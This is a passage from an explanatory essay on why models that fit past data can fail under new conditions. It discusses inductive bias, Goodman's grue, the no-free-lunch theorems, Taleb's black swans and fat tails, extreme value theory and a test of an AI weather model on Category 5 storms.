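Vafa and colleagues' experiments with the board game Othello suggest what such networks learn instead. They trained networks on records of games until the move each network rated most likely was nearly always legal. When they trained a network further to reconstruct the board from the moves so far, it often got the board wrong, but the legal moves on its board frequently matched those on the real one. Different boards can allow the same next moves, so a network can predict moves well with only a partial picture of the board.

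The design of the network can affect which rule it finds. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) showed this in a simplified version of the planetary task. Liu and colleagues first noted that the earlier experiment had handicapped its network by dividing each coordinate into 7,000 separate symbols, without any initial information that neighbouring symbols stood for neighbouring places. They used continuous coordinates instead, and added noise to the training data so that small errors would not build up. They then varied how many past positions the network could use.

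With 100 past positions as input, the researchers could read the dimensions of each planet's elliptical orbit from the network's internal activity almost perfectly (R² of 0.998), but the force of gravity less well (about 0.9). With only two past positions, they could recover the force better than the orbit's dimensions, with an R² of 0.999 for the force. They called the first kind of network Keplerian, after Kepler, who described the orbits as ellipses, and the second Newtonian.

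The Keplerian networks predicted better, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. A developer who chose between the two by their held-out error would therefore have picked the one that had found the force law less precisely. The ellipse is the better tool if the planets stay in their orbits. But if a collision knocked a planet into a new orbit, a rule that fits an ellipse to the last 100 positions would mix the old orbit with the new one for some time, whereas a rule that calculates the force from the last two positions could follow the new orbit almost immediately.

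Liu and colleagues expect the Newtonian networks to work better under new conditions, but they present this as speculation and did not test it. Their method also has a weakness that Vafa and colleagues had pointed out. Even if researchers can read a quantity from a network's activity, the network may not use that quantity to make its predictions.

### What decides which rule a learner returns?

The rules in F* all fit the data, so something other than the data must determine which one a learner adopts. Researchers use the term inductive bias for whatever makes a learner prefer one such rule over another. In the planetary experiment, the limit of two past positions acted as an inductive bias towards a force law. In the sentence experiment, according to McCoy and colleagues, the network's biases were too weak to determine how it treated word order. Training favoured many solutions equally,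 so small chance differences at the start determined which one the network reached. The researchers contrast this with children, who hear very different sentences from one another and still arrive at similar grammars.

Neural networks also have consistent biases, the best known of which is a preference for simple patterns. One measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that would produce a given piece of data. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) reports that modern networks favour data of low complexity. Even untrained GPT language models with random settings showed this preference. It probably helps large networks predict new cases, because most of the data that people care about has a good deal of simple structure.

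The simplest pattern may still be a shortcut. Teney and colleagues give the example of photographs in which birds usually appear in natural scenery and cars usually appear in cities. A model can label most of them correctly by recognising either the object or the background. If the background is easier to recognise, a preference for simple features favours the wrong rule, and the model may mislabel a bird in a street. To prevent this, someone has to add the information that the label refers to the object. (A similar ambiguity can affect the goals that an AI system acquires, if two different goals lead to the same behaviour in training.)

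Building in a general preference for shapes over colours and textures would not be enough, because the opposite preference can make more sense for segmenting medical images, as Teney and colleagues note. Their experiments suggest that developers can often find alternative rules if they look for them. They trained several models at once and penalised them for relying on the same features. On a task of answering questions about pictures, this produced three models that agreed on most of the training and validation data but used different parts of the picture. Ordinary training would have returned only one model, and the developer would have had no sign that others were possible.

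### Should we choose the simplest rule?

One way to choose between rules is to pick the simplest one that fits the data, a principle usually known as Occam's razor. This is good advice in many cases. For example, a table that lists every past case with its answer and guesses at random about everything else fits the past perfectly, but almost anyone would reject it in favour of a short rule that fits nearly as well.

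But choosing the simplest rule does not always work. The two epidemics follow the same equations with the same number of unknowns, so neither is obviously simpler. In the turkey's case, choosing the simplest rule gives the wrong one, because "fed every day" is shorter than any rule that mentions the farmer's plans.

Which rule looks simpler can depend on the language used to state it. Goodman showed this with a second word, "bleen", which applies to things examined before t if they are blue, and to all other things if they are green. To an English speaker, "grue" and "bleen" look needlessly complicated because their definitions mention a date. To people who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as their basic colour words, "green" would look complicated for the same reason, because it applies to things examined before t if they are grue, and to all other things if they are bleen. The two sets of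 definitions have the same form, so a measure of simplicity that counts words will prefer "all emeralds are green" in English and "all emeralds are grue" in the other language.

Kolmogorov complexity has the same problem, because the length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. Changing the language alters that length by at most a fixed amount, roughly the length of a program that translates between the two languages. This hardly matters for very long data, but the "green" and "grue" rules differ by only one short clause, so changing the language can easily reverse which rule is shorter.

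Norton argues that Goodman's puzzle depends on the symmetry being perfect, which it rarely is. If we kept it perfect by translating all of science into grue-like terms, he says, we would have strong reason to think that the two descriptions state the same facts in different words, so we would not need to choose between them. Ordinarily, we know other facts that are left untranslated, and these break the symmetry. For example, emeralds get their colour mainly from traces of chromium or vanadium, which absorb certain wavelengths of light, and this chemistry does not depend on when somebody first looks at the stone.

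This seems a good answer for emeralds, but it depends on knowledge that did not come from counting green emeralds. Norton claims to have resolved only what was new in Goodman's riddle, and leaves open the older question of how to choose between continuations. A model trained only on early case counts lacks such background knowledge unless someone supplies it through the data or the learner's design.

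### The no-free-lunch theorems

The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert published in 1996, show that if every possible pattern were equally likely, even a clever learner could not choose reliably among rules that fit the same data without outside help. Suppose a learner has to give yes-or-no answers for ten cases and has seen the right answers for eight. The other two have four possible combinations of answers. If all four are equally likely, any learner will get one of the two right on average, whether it continues the pattern it has seen or reverses it. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) states the general result that all classifiers have the same average performance over all possible distributions.

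The No Free Lunch theorems also apply to held-out testing. One scientist might try several learning methods and keep whichever did best on held-out data, while another keeps whichever did worst. Both procedures are themselves ways of learning from data, so the theorems give us no prior reason to prefer the first scientist's conclusions about unseen cases, as *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) explains.

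Almost everyone would still prefer simple rules, and with good reason. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) objects that the No Free Lunch theorems assume every way of filling in the missing test answers is equally likely whatever the training data, which already implies that the training data contain no evidence about those answers. Nobody could learn anything under that assumption, but the world does not seem to satisfy it. According to *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, virtually no dataset drawn that way could be compressed much, whereas the datasets people actually use are highly compressible. The theorems are therefore a poor argument against machine learning, or against a general preference for simple rules.

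They do show that any learner's success depends on a match between its biases and the problem, and the regularity of the world guarantees only part of that match. That regularity is a reason to prefer a short rule to a long list of exceptions, but we can't use it to tell which of two short rules will still hold in conditions nobody has sampled. Teney and colleagues conclude that we cannot use performance on the original distribution to select a model for new conditions without further assumptions.

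Such an assumption is sometimes modest and easy to check. In the epidemic example, suppose doctors follow some patients and find that they stay infectious for about seven days. Early case counts fix b − 1/D at 0.2, so b must be about 0.34 and R about 2.4. The formula then predicts that about 22% of the population will be infected at the peak, which rules out both earlier forecasts.

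## What does Taleb's black swan argument claim, and how well does it hold?

In the epidemic example, doctors could find the missing number because they already had patients to follow. Taleb's argument is about events with no earlier cases to study. He thinks a few such events shape the world more than all the ordinary ones on record.

### Black swans and grey swans

Taleb (2007), in *Prologue to The Black Swan*, defines a black swan as an event that has a large impact, seems explicable afterwards, and whose possibility nothing in the past convincingly pointed to. Black swans can be good or bad, and his examples include the outbreak of war in 1914, the stock market crash of 1987 and the spread of the internet. An earlier article, Edge's *Learning to Expect the Unexpected*, gives much the same definition and uses it to criticise the official inquiry into the attacks of 11 September 2001.

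The name comes from the old European belief that all swans are white, which lasted until Europeans reached Australia. The first black swan surprised some ornithologists but harmed nobody. In a footnote to a later version of the prologue, *On the Plumage of Birds*, Taleb explains that his subject is how much exceptional events contribute to the total and how this makes prediction harder, rather than the philosophers' question of whether an exception is possible.

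The book's *Glossary* also defines a grey swan as an event that we can partly take into account, although we cannot calculate its properties precisely. Earthquakes, bestselling books and stock market crashes are examples. A homeowner near a geological fault can buy earthquake insurance even if the local records contain no earthquake. Taleb lists the 1987 crash as a black swan but stock market crashes in general as grey swans, which is consistent only if the classification depends on what people had allowed for.

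### Mediocristan and Extremistan

Taleb divides random quantities between two imaginary countries, Mediocristan and Extremistan. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) describes Mediocristan as the place where no single observation can do much to change the statistical properties of a large sample, and Extremistan as the place where rare events largely determine those properties. The tails of a distribution are its extreme values. Quantities in Mediocristan have thin tails, and those in Extremistan have fat tails.

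Body weight belongs to Mediocristan and wealth to Extremistan. If 1,000 people weigh 70 kg on average, adding someone who weighs 600 kg raises the total by less than 1%. Taleb says that adding Bill Gates to a sample of 1,000 people would multiply its total wealth by more than 100,000. This seems too high for most samples. If the 1,000 people had $100,000 each and Gates had $50 billion, the total would grow about 500-fold, but Gates would still hold 99.8% of it.

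A more formal boundary appears in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014), which Taleb wrote with colleagues. They place it at the class of distributions for which a very large sum is about as large as its largest member. In symbols, for independent draws from one distribution,

P(sum > x) / P(largest draw > x) → 1 as x grows.

If two strangers have a combined height of 4.2 metres, each is probably about 2.1 metres tall. But if they have a combined fortune of $1 billion, one of them probably owns nearly all of it.

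The two countries also differ in how far a value that passes a threshold can be expected to exceed it. In a developed country, Taleb says, a newborn girl can expect to live to about 79. At 79 she can expect another 10 years, and at 90 another 4.7, so the expected excess shrinks as the threshold rises. In his data on financial losses, the excess grows. Losses worse than 5 units average about 8, those worse than 50 average about 80, and those worse than 100 average about 250.

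Taleb describes such quantities with a power law, in which the chance of exceeding a value x is

P(X > x) = (m/x)^α,

where m is the smallest possible value and a lower α means a fatter tail. If α is above 1, the average of all values above x is x·α/(α − 1). An average of 8 above 5, or of 80 above 50, corresponds to an α of about 2.7. Because the average is always the same multiple of the threshold, there is no typical size for a disaster. Knowing that a loss will exceed some limit says little about how far it will go.

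### The ludic fallacy and the casino

The ludic fallacy, from the Latin word for a game, is the mistake of treating uncertainty in life like uncertainty in games, where players know the rules and the odds. In a draft chapter of the book, *The Ludic Fallacy, or the Uncertainty of the Nerd*, Taleb tells two invented characters that a coin is fair and has just landed heads 99 times in a row, then asks each the chance of tails on the next toss. Dr John, an engineer, says one half. Fat Tony, a businessman, says no more than 1%, because the coin must be loaded.

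Dr John's answer follows from what Taleb told him, but Tony's is the better guess about a real coin. A fair coin gives 99 heads in a row about once in 6 × 10²⁹ attempts. Even if only one coin in a billion had two heads, anyone who saw such a run should be almost certain that the coin was one of them. Hoeffding's inequality has the same limitation as Dr John's answer, because its margin of error doesn't account for someone changing the coin.

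Taleb prepared this argument for a conference at a Las Vegas casino. He planned to say that a casino was the wrong place to discuss uncertainty, because its odds are almost computable. He then learned that the casino's largest losses had nothing to do with its games. The draft refers to six of them, "incurred or narrowly avoided", and describes four:

- A tiger maimed a star of the casino's main show, at a cost of about $100 million.
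- A contractor who had been hurt on a building site tried to dynamite the casino.
- An employee hid tax forms about gamblers' winnings under a desk for years, which led to a very large fine and could have cost the casino its licence.
- Kidnappers took the owner's daughter, and the ransom came out of the casino's cash, which Taleb says broke gambling law.

Gilbert, in *Embrace Black Swans to Avoid Financial Disaster, Urges Taleb*, a review of the printed book, identifies the casino as the Mirage and quotes Taleb's estimate that risks outside the casino's models exceeded those in them by almost 1,000 to one. That ratio is somewhat suspect. According to the draft, one high-stakes gambler can win or lose several million dollars in a single bout, and a thousand times that is several billion, far more than the tiger cost. The ratio therefore seems to depend on how Taleb priced disasters that did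 not happen, such as the explosion. Gambling losses may also have been small because the casino spent hundreds of millions of dollars to control them.

The example works without the ratio. Suppose the casino had fitted a model of gambling losses to some nights at the tables and tested it on others. The model could have predicted those losses very well, but a million more nights of table data would not have revealed the tax forms under the desk. The tiger is a less clear case, because the managers had considered the danger that it might leap into the audience. But nobody had thought of insuring against an attack on the performer who had reared it.

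### The four quadrants

In the book's prologue, Taleb called the bell curve a "Great Intellectual Fraud" and gave the impression that statistics is of little use outside games. In *The Fourth Quadrant*, published in September 2008 during the financial crisis, he made a narrower claim about where statistics fails. He sorted decisions by whether the tails are thin or fat, and by whether they depend on a yes-or-no outcome or on the size of the outcome.

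| | Thin tails | Fat tails |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no stakes | First quadrant: a bet on a coin toss | Second quadrant: a fixed bet on whether share prices will rise tomorrow |
| Size-dependent stakes | Third quadrant: the total weight of passengers on a ferry | Fourth quadrant: a bank's total losses on its investments |

In the second quadrant, a crash counts as one lost bet, the same as a small fall in prices, so fat tails don't change the margin of error that Hoeffding's inequality gives. In the third, the size of each outcome matters, but extreme outcomes are so unlikely that a moderate sample gives a good estimate of the average. In the fourth, size matters and extreme outcomes are more likely, so one case can outweigh all the others. If the largest possible loss has no known limit, Hoeffding's inequality gives no margin of error.

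Knowing that the tail follows a power law is not enough to estimate the probability of a rare event, because analysts still have to estimate α. Taleb made more than 40,000 estimates of α from different samples of economic data and reports an average error of more than 1. Raising α from 2 to 3 lowers the chance of an event at least 100 times the minimum size from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million.

The boundaries between Taleb's four quadrants are not always clear. A question about a fat-tailed quantity can look like a yes-or-no question when the size is what matters. Taleb says that many people predicted the First World War, but nobody predicted its scale. Even a true yes-or-no question is hard to answer from past data if the event is very rare. Taleb also assigns to Extremistan anything whose distribution he does not know. This is a sensible precaution, but it means that the fourth quadrant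 includes both quantities known to have fat tails and quantities whose distributions are unknown.

### One day in forty years

Taleb's evidence comes from more than 20 million pieces of economic data. His most striking result concerns kurtosis, which measures how much extreme values contribute to a distribution's spread. To calculate it, an analyst raises each day's difference from the average to the fourth power, averages the results and divides by the square of the variance. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3.

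Taleb reports that in each of several series, including oil, silver, sugar, the S&P 500 index of American shares, Japan's Nikkei index and British interest rates, a single day accounted for 70–90% of the kurtosis over 40 years. Kurtosis is calculated from the fourth power of each day's distance from the average, so extreme days count heavily. Forty years contain about 10,000 trading days. If daily changes followed a bell curve, the most extreme one would usually be about four standard deviations from the average and would contribute less than 1% of the kurtosis. But if one day is 20 standard deviations out, its fourth power is 160,000, compared with about 30,000 for all the other days together, so it accounts for 84% of the total.

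This is strong evidence against using a bell curve for these markets. But kurtosis uses fourth powers, which greatly magnify extremes, so the result does not show that a single day produced most of the movement in prices. In the same calculation, the extreme day accounts for only about 4% of the variance, which uses squares. The result matters more for measurement, because the precision of an estimated variance depends on the kurtosis. If the kurtosis depends on whether one particular day is in the record, nobody can say how accurate the estimated variance is, or how reliable a loss limit based on it would be.

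A single day can matter much more, depending on what someone owns. Taleb cites a portfolio of derivatives (contracts whose value depends on another price) tied to British interest rates. Close to 99% of its variation over 20 years came on the day the European Monetary System collapsed.

### Fat tails, missing causes and exposure

Taleb's phrase covers three dangers that can occur separately, and a held-out test would deal differently with each.

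A stable process with fat tails is the easiest for such a test to detect, at least in principle. Its extremes come from the same distribution as the ordinary cases, so a large enough test set will contain some. But the sample needed may be far larger than anyone can collect, and, as with the fire alarm, the test must score the size of each error.

A held-out test can miss a hidden mechanism, meaning a cause that never appeared in the data, even when every recorded quantity has thin tails. The tiger, for example, never appeared in the casino's gambling records. *Black Swans, Fat Tails, and me* (2012), a post on the blog Crooked Timber, takes the extreme position that large stock market crashes are not tail events, because they belong to no probability distribution. If so, fitting a fatter tail would not help. This position seems too strong for daily price movements, which analysts can at least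 count, but it fits the tax forms well.

Exposure, or how much someone gains or loses from an event, depends on the person using the model. Suppose two investors rely on the same forecasts of share prices. One invests only her own money, and the other borrows $29 for every dollar of his own. If prices unexpectedly fall by 4%, she loses 4% of her money and he loses 120% of his. The model's error on held-out data is the same for both, so a test could reveal the difference only if someone converted each error into each investor's gain or loss. Taleb thinks exposure matters more than knowledge of the distribution, and writes that "it is the exposure (or payoff) that creates the complexity".

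### The statisticians' replies

In 2007, *The American Statistician* published several responses to the book and a reply from Taleb. MacTutor, an online archive on the history of mathematics, has extracts from them on its page *Reviews of Taleb's Black Swan*.

Robert Lund agreed that the extremes of a distribution often matter more than its average. He thought Taleb's real concern was with things missing from the sample, not with defects in statistics, and he asked what was being modelled in the casino example and what the sampled data represented. These are fair questions, since a model of gambling losses is not wrong because it leaves out a tiger attack. But they support Taleb's warning as much as they answer it, because the managers' mistake, if they made one, was to treat a model of one kind of loss as if it covered the casino's risks in general.

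Peter Westfall and Joseph Hilbe recommended the book for its ideas but accused Taleb of making the error he describes. They said he had met a few statisticians who ignore extreme values and concluded from this small, biased sample that all statisticians do. Aaron Brown, a friend of Taleb's, found little in the book that was new to the profession and judged it "maybe 20 percent wrong". He thought the errors led Taleb to seriously overstate his claims about central matters of statistical practice.

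In reply, Taleb wrote that the book criticises statistics only in a narrow but important set of circumstances. He praised its success with measurement errors, gambling, thermodynamics and quantum mechanics, and in psychological experiments, where an extreme result counts as only one observation. This position is close to the four-quadrant argument he made the following year. His reply defends that later argument well but the book less well, because the book's prologue says that almost everything in social life comes from rare shocks and jumps. The critics were right that the book overstated its case, and the narrower claim is the one worth testing.

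Gelman (2007), in *Thoughts inspired by Nassim Taleb's 'Fooled by Randomness' and 'The Black Swan'*, pointed out that statisticians already have models for extremes. One is Student's t distribution, which looks like a bell curve in the middle but has fatter tails. Under a common version with three "degrees of freedom" (the setting that determines how fat the tails are), a fall of more than ten standard deviations happens about once in 4,800 trading days, or 19 years. Under a bell curve, nobody should expect one in the lifetime of the universe. In a later talk, *Taming Black Swans* (2023), Allen Downey similarly argued that statistical tools can identify such distributions and improve predictions of rare events.

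Gelman and Downey show that attacking the bell curve does not discredit statistics as a whole. Taleb would reply that the analyst has to choose the degrees of freedom, and that the rare extremes are the data most relevant to that choice. The book's glossary describes a circular problem in which we need data to find the distribution, but need to know the distribution to tell how much data is enough. A fat-tailed model can usefully turn some black swans grey, but only those that come from the process it describes.

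The opposite objection is that Taleb trusts theory too little. *Book Review*, a post on the blog Slate Star Codex, compares two drugs that cure the same disease equally well. One gives half of its patients a mild headache, and the other kills one patient in 10,000. A doctor who judges by experience alone will probably prefer the second, because its patients seem happier. Only some understanding of how the drug works could warn the doctor about the deaths in advance. Taleb accepts that rarer events require more theory, but he regards theories as fragile, so the disagreement is about how far to trust a theory that the available data cannot check.

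### Dragon kings

The physicist Didier Sornette rejects the idea that the largest events are generally unpredictable. If earthquakes of every size follow a single power law, a great earthquake is just a small one that did not stop growing, and its beginning gives no warning of its size. *Prediction* (2010) attributes this picture to the black swan argument and offers "dragon kings" as a rebuttal. Dragon kings are extreme events that have their own causes and do not follow the power law that fits smaller events.

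Sornette (2009), in *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises*, reports examples from six fields, including city sizes, epileptic seizures, earthquakes and financial losses. He associates them with tipping points, where a system changes from one kind of behaviour to another, and argues that a system approaching such a point can show detectable symptoms.

In finance, Sornette looks at drawdowns, the total losses over unbroken runs of falling prices. Five daily falls of 5% in a row make a drawdown of about 23%. If falls of that size were independent and each happened on one day in 200, the chance of five in a row would be about 3 in a trillion. When such runs occur, it is reasonable to suspect that each fall is helping to cause the next, for example because investors copy one another or have to sell shares to repay loans. A model that treats daily changes as independent would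 miss this even if it described each day's distribution perfectly. In *Mastering Uncertainty* (2025), Sornette says his group gave advance warning of the 2006 peak in American house prices and of large falls in Chinese share prices.

Taleb's argument needs to allow for such cases, since some disasters build up in ways that an informed observer could watch. But successful warnings alone don't show how predictable crises are. We also need to know how many warnings were false and how many crises came without one. Even establishing that an extreme event is a dragon king is difficult. Under a power law with tail exponent α, the chance that the largest event is more than r times the size of the second largest is r^(−α). If α is 2, the largest is more than three times the size of the second largest in one sample out of nine, even with no special cause.

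If dragon kings are real, held-out testing is less reliable for extremes, because a model can fit the small events perfectly and still contain no information about what causes the large ones. One remedy would then be to study those causes directly, which Taleb's account tends to discourage.

### A black swan for whom?

Critics also complain that whether an event is a black swan depends on the observer. Taleb agrees, and in *On the Plumage of Birds* he calls the search for an "objective Black Swan" readers' most severe mistake. The attacks of 11 September were a black swan for the victims but not for the people who planned them. He adds that surprise helped cause the attacks, because airlines would have locked the cockpit doors if they had taken the possibility seriously. The economist Paul Davidson, in one of the MacTutor extracts, notes that this makes Taleb's uncertainty a matter of what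 people know, whereas John Maynard Keynes saw uncertainty as a feature of the world.

The more serious problem is that the theory can hardly fail if people apply the label only after an event, because every surprise counts as support and any disaster that somebody foresaw is excluded. For example, many commentators called the COVID-19 pandemic a black swan, but Taleb said it was not one because a global pandemic was bound to happen eventually. The 2008 financial crisis is also weaker evidence than he suggests for his claim that statistical methods brought down the banks, because many homebuyers who had never used a statistical model made the same bet on house prices as the banks. Taleb says that anecdotes chosen to fit a story are not evidence, so his case has to rest more on the market data than on the famous disasters.

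People can avoid much of the hindsight problem by stating whose expectations count and recording them in advance. Before using a predictive model, they can write down which events it treats as impossible or too rare to matter. If one of those events then happens and has a large impact, it was a black swan for the people who relied on the model, even if someone else expected it.

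## Can the risk of a missing event be estimated from the data in hand?

Someone who lists in advance the events that a model treats as too rare to matter still has to judge how rare they could be. Data with no examples of an event still provide some information about how often it happens and, with further assumptions, can provide some about how large it would be.

### Counting trials without a failure

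The simplest evidence is how long the record runs without the event. The trader described earlier, who faced a 1 in 5,000 chance of a ruinous loss each day, had an 82% chance of getting through 1,000 days without one. We can reverse that calculation to find how large the daily risk could be, given 1,000 days without such a loss.

If each trial fails independently with probability p, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the less likely a clean record becomes. Its chance falls to 5% when

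(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

After n trials without a failure, we can rule out any failure rate above about 3/n with 95% confidence, a result statisticians call the rule of three. If the rate were higher, n trials would pass without a failure less than 5% of the time.

The trader's 1,000 days therefore rule out a daily risk above about 1 in 330. Ruling out a risk of 1 in 5,000 would take 15,000 days without the event, or about 60 years of trading. The rule still gives a much tighter bound than Hoeffding's inequality when a model makes no mistakes. For 10,000 held-out cases without an error, it puts the true error below 0.03%, compared with 1.4% using Hoeffding's inequality.

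The trials have to be independent draws from one distribution. Suppose again that a hidden condition takes a new value each January. If the bad value has not appeared in ten years, the data rule out only a yearly chance above about 26% (with so few trials, the exact equation gives a somewhat lower limit than 3/n). An analyst who counted the million cases from those years as a million independent trials would wrongly put the limit at 3 in a million.

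The post *Historical Validation Misses Black Swans* applies this kind of counting to finance. In its example, a trading program averages a profit only if it survives 99.999% of financial crises, and the author concludes that validating it on historical data would require 100,000 crises. The point is sound, but the number is too low. If the true failure rate were 1 in 100,000, the program would have a 37% chance of surviving 100,000 crises, so such a record would be weak evidence that the rate was any lower. The rule of three requires about 300,000 crises without a failure, which would take 300,000 years at one crisis a year.

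The post's general formula is also wrong. According to the formula, a confidence of 1 − ε requires at least 1/(1 − ε) cases, which for ε = 0.00001 is barely more than one. The author presumably meant 1/ε, which does give 100,000. Even then, a single number has to serve both as the failure rate that we want to rule out and as the chance that a clean record misleads us. If ε is the failure rate and d is that chance, the requirement is

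n ≥ ln(1/d) / ε,

or about 3/ε for 95% confidence and 4.6/ε for 99%.

The target of 99.999% depends on what a failure costs. It fits a program that loses about 100,000 times as much when it fails as it earns in a crisis it survives. If the owner borrowed less, so that a failure cost only 19 times what the program earns in a crisis it survives, the program would break even at a failure rate of 1 in 20, and about 60 crises would be enough. The shortage of crises would limit any method whose only evidence was its track record, including human judgement, though the post's author takes it as a reason to expect little from neural networks in such decisions.

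### How slowly averages settle

The rule of three puts an upper bound on how often an event happens, but not on how much harm it does. To estimate the harm we need an average, and the fatter the tail, the more data it takes to get a reliable one.

The typical error of an average of n bell-curve observations shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so four times as much data halves it. Under a power law with a tail exponent α between 1 and 2, the error eventually shrinks in proportion to

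1 / n^(1 − 1/α).

In the "80/20" pattern, a fifth of the people own four-fifths of the wealth. This corresponds to a tail exponent α of about 1.16. The error in the sample average then shrinks only as n^(−0.14), where n is the sample size, so halving it takes about 150 times as much data. About nine in ten observations from such a distribution are below its true average. Most samples miss the largest values, so their averages are too low.

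In *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, Taleb writes that it takes about 10¹¹ observations (100 billion) from an 80/20 distribution to stabilise the average as well as 30 observations from a bell curve. His earlier paper, *How Much Data Do You Need?* (2018), put the requirement at more than 10⁹ (one billion). The two figures come from different calculations, but they do not strictly conflict because the earlier one is a lower limit.

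The book's figure is for a stable distribution, the form that sums of such power-law quantities approach, with the same scale parameter as the bell curve. If α is 1.14, the typical error of a single observation is then more than four times as large as for the bell curve, and averaging has to offset that difference too. The 2018 paper gives both distributions the same typical error at the start, uses a one-sided Pareto distribution and relies on an approximate formula. This formula seems to overstate the number of observations needed. For Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, it gives 120 observations to match 30 from a bell curve, but a direct calculation gives fewer than 50.

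The number of observations needed also changes a great deal with α. By the book's method, it is about 160 billion at an α of 1.14 but about 4 billion at 1.16. If the stable distribution and the bell curve start with the same typical error, the number at 1.14 is about a million. So 10¹¹ is better read as an illustration than as a fixed property of 80/20 distributions. But even a million is more than 30,000 times the number needed for the bell curve.

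### The highest flood so far

Taleb gives the example of someone who plans a levee, a bank that keeps a river from flooding, by looking up the worst flood on record. If the planner assumes the record covers every possible flood, a worse one appears impossible. But the worst flood on record was worse than every flood before it, so the same method would have ruled it out beforehand.

We can calculate how often floods will break records without knowing much about them. If each year's highest water level is an independent draw from the same distribution, every year is equally likely to hold the record. So after 100 years of measurements, the chance that the next 50 years will include a flood higher than any measured so far is 50 in 150, or one third.

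How far a new record exceeds the old one depends on the tail of the distribution. Under a power law with tail exponent α, values above the old record are on average twice the record if α is 2, and one and a half times the record if α is 3. Under a bell curve, a new record is usually only slightly higher than the old one.

Taleb suggests estimating α first and calculating the average from it. If a quantity follows a Pareto distribution with a known minimum m, its average is m·α/(α − 1). The usual estimate of α divides the number of observations by the sum of ln(x/m) over all of them. The logarithm prevents any single huge value from dominating the sum, and the small observations help determine the shape of the unseen part of the distribution. With 10,000 observations from a true 80/20 distribution, an average calculated this way would typically be wrong by about 5%, while the ordinary average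 of the same data would typically be wrong by more than a third.

This improvement depends on the power law holding across the whole distribution. In real data, often only the largest values follow a power law, which leaves far fewer observations for estimating α. Taleb's estimates of α from economic data had an average error of more than 1, as the previous section described. An error of that size would make the method useless for an 80/20 quantity, because the calculated average is infinite when α is 1 or less.

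The errors can also be one-sided. Taleb cites work by Rafał Weron showing that analysts who fit a stable distribution are more likely to overestimate α, which makes the tails look thinner than they are. Argentina's stock market fell so far on 12 August 2019 that the drop changed the apparent shape of its tail. A record of quiet days can't rule out fat tails, since a single extreme day could still show that the tails aren't thin.

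### Extreme value theory

Extreme value theory needs a weaker assumption, because it concerns only the largest observations. Under fairly general conditions, the amounts by which observations exceed a high threshold approach one family of distributions, whatever the rest of the data look like:

P(excess > y) = (1 + ξy/s)^(−1/ξ).

Here s sets the scale and ξ (the Greek letter xi) sets the shape. A positive ξ gives a power law with α = 1/ξ. As ξ approaches zero, the formula becomes the exponential e^(−y/s). If ξ is negative, y has an upper limit.

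Suppose a town has recorded 50 floods above 3 metres in 100 years, and they exceeded that mark by half a metre on average. The table shows what three shapes with that average excess would imply.

| Shape ξ | Type of tail | Level exceeded once in 100 years on average | Level exceeded once in 1,000 years on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | Upper limit at 5.2 m | 4.5 m | 4.8 m |
| 0 | Exponential | 5.0 m | 6.1 m |
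| 0.3 | Power law, α about 3.3 | 5.6 m | 9.4 m |

An estimate of ξ from 50 floods has a standard error of about 0.14, so the town could hardly distinguish the exponential tail from either of the others. It would have a reasonable estimate of the 100-year flood, which is about as rare as the rarest event in its records. Its estimate of the 1,000-year flood would depend mostly on an assumption about ξ.

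The theory describes a limit, and the data may not show whether the threshold is high enough for the limit to be a good approximation. The theory also assumes that larger floods will come from the same process as the recorded ones. If all 50 recorded floods followed heavy rain, they provide no information about a flood from a dam failure upstream.

### Can a weather model learn strong storms from weak ones?

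A curve fitted to flood levels does not account for how floods arise. A trained weather model might extrapolate better, because weak and strong storms obey the same physical laws, which the model could in principle learn from the weak ones.

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested this with FourCastNet, a neural network that predicts the global atmosphere six hours ahead and repeats the step to make longer forecasts. The training data covered 1979 to 2015. Air pressure at the centre of a tropical cyclone falls as the storm strengthens, so the team made one training set by removing every sample in which the pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hectopascals (hPa). The removed samples made up a quarter of the data and included roughly all storms of Category 3 and above on the five-category hurricane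 scale. For a control, they removed the same amount of data at random but kept the strong storms. They trained five copies of the network on each set, with different random starting values.

The test used 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, each forecast from 51 slightly different starting conditions. The networks trained on all the data and the control networks both forecast these storms fairly well, though their predicted storms were somewhat too weak. The networks trained without strong storms predicted pressures barely below 980 hPa, while the actual storms fell below 970 hPa. When a forecast started with a storm already stronger than any in their training data, these networks predicted that the storm would weaken.

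In 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds increased by 85 miles per hour in 24 hours. Nearly all the forecasts from the full and control networks reached Category 5, but about a day late. All 255 forecasts from the networks trained without strong storms showed Lee weakening at first, and none predicted a pressure below 980 hPa in five days. Anyone who relied on those forecasts would have prepared for a moderate Category 3 storm.

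The usual measures of accuracy did not reveal this. The three versions scored similarly on global weather, tropical weather and storms of Category 1 and 2. The network trained without strong storms predicted the paths of Category 5 storms about as well as the full one, probably because the large-scale winds that steer storms are not rare. The control shows that the smaller amount of training data was not the cause.

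Training on strong storms from one ocean helped the model predict them in another. The team trained two more versions, one without strong storms from the Western Pacific and one without strong storms from the North Atlantic, and tested each on Category 5 storms in the ocean left out. Both did much better than the version trained without strong tropical storms from any ocean, and they predicted pressures well below 970 hPa for many of the storms. On 3 of the 13 Western Pacific storms, the version trained without strong storms from that ocean did about as well as the version trained on the full data.

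All the versions were trained on storms outside the tropics with equally low pressure, but this was not enough. Those storms get their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, while tropical cyclones get it from the heat that water vapour releases as it condenses. Examples from elsewhere seem to have helped only when the same mechanism drove the storms.

The experiment covers one network and one type of extreme weather. Sun and colleagues expect other current weather models to share the weakness, because most learn in a similar way, but they did not test them. They did check one popular remedy, which is to make a model's forecasts follow physical laws. Forecasts from both the full network and the one trained without strong storms broke the normal balance between wind and pressure near the centre of a strong cyclone. Since the full network still forecast the storms fairly well, the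 broken balance was probably not the main reason the other network failed.

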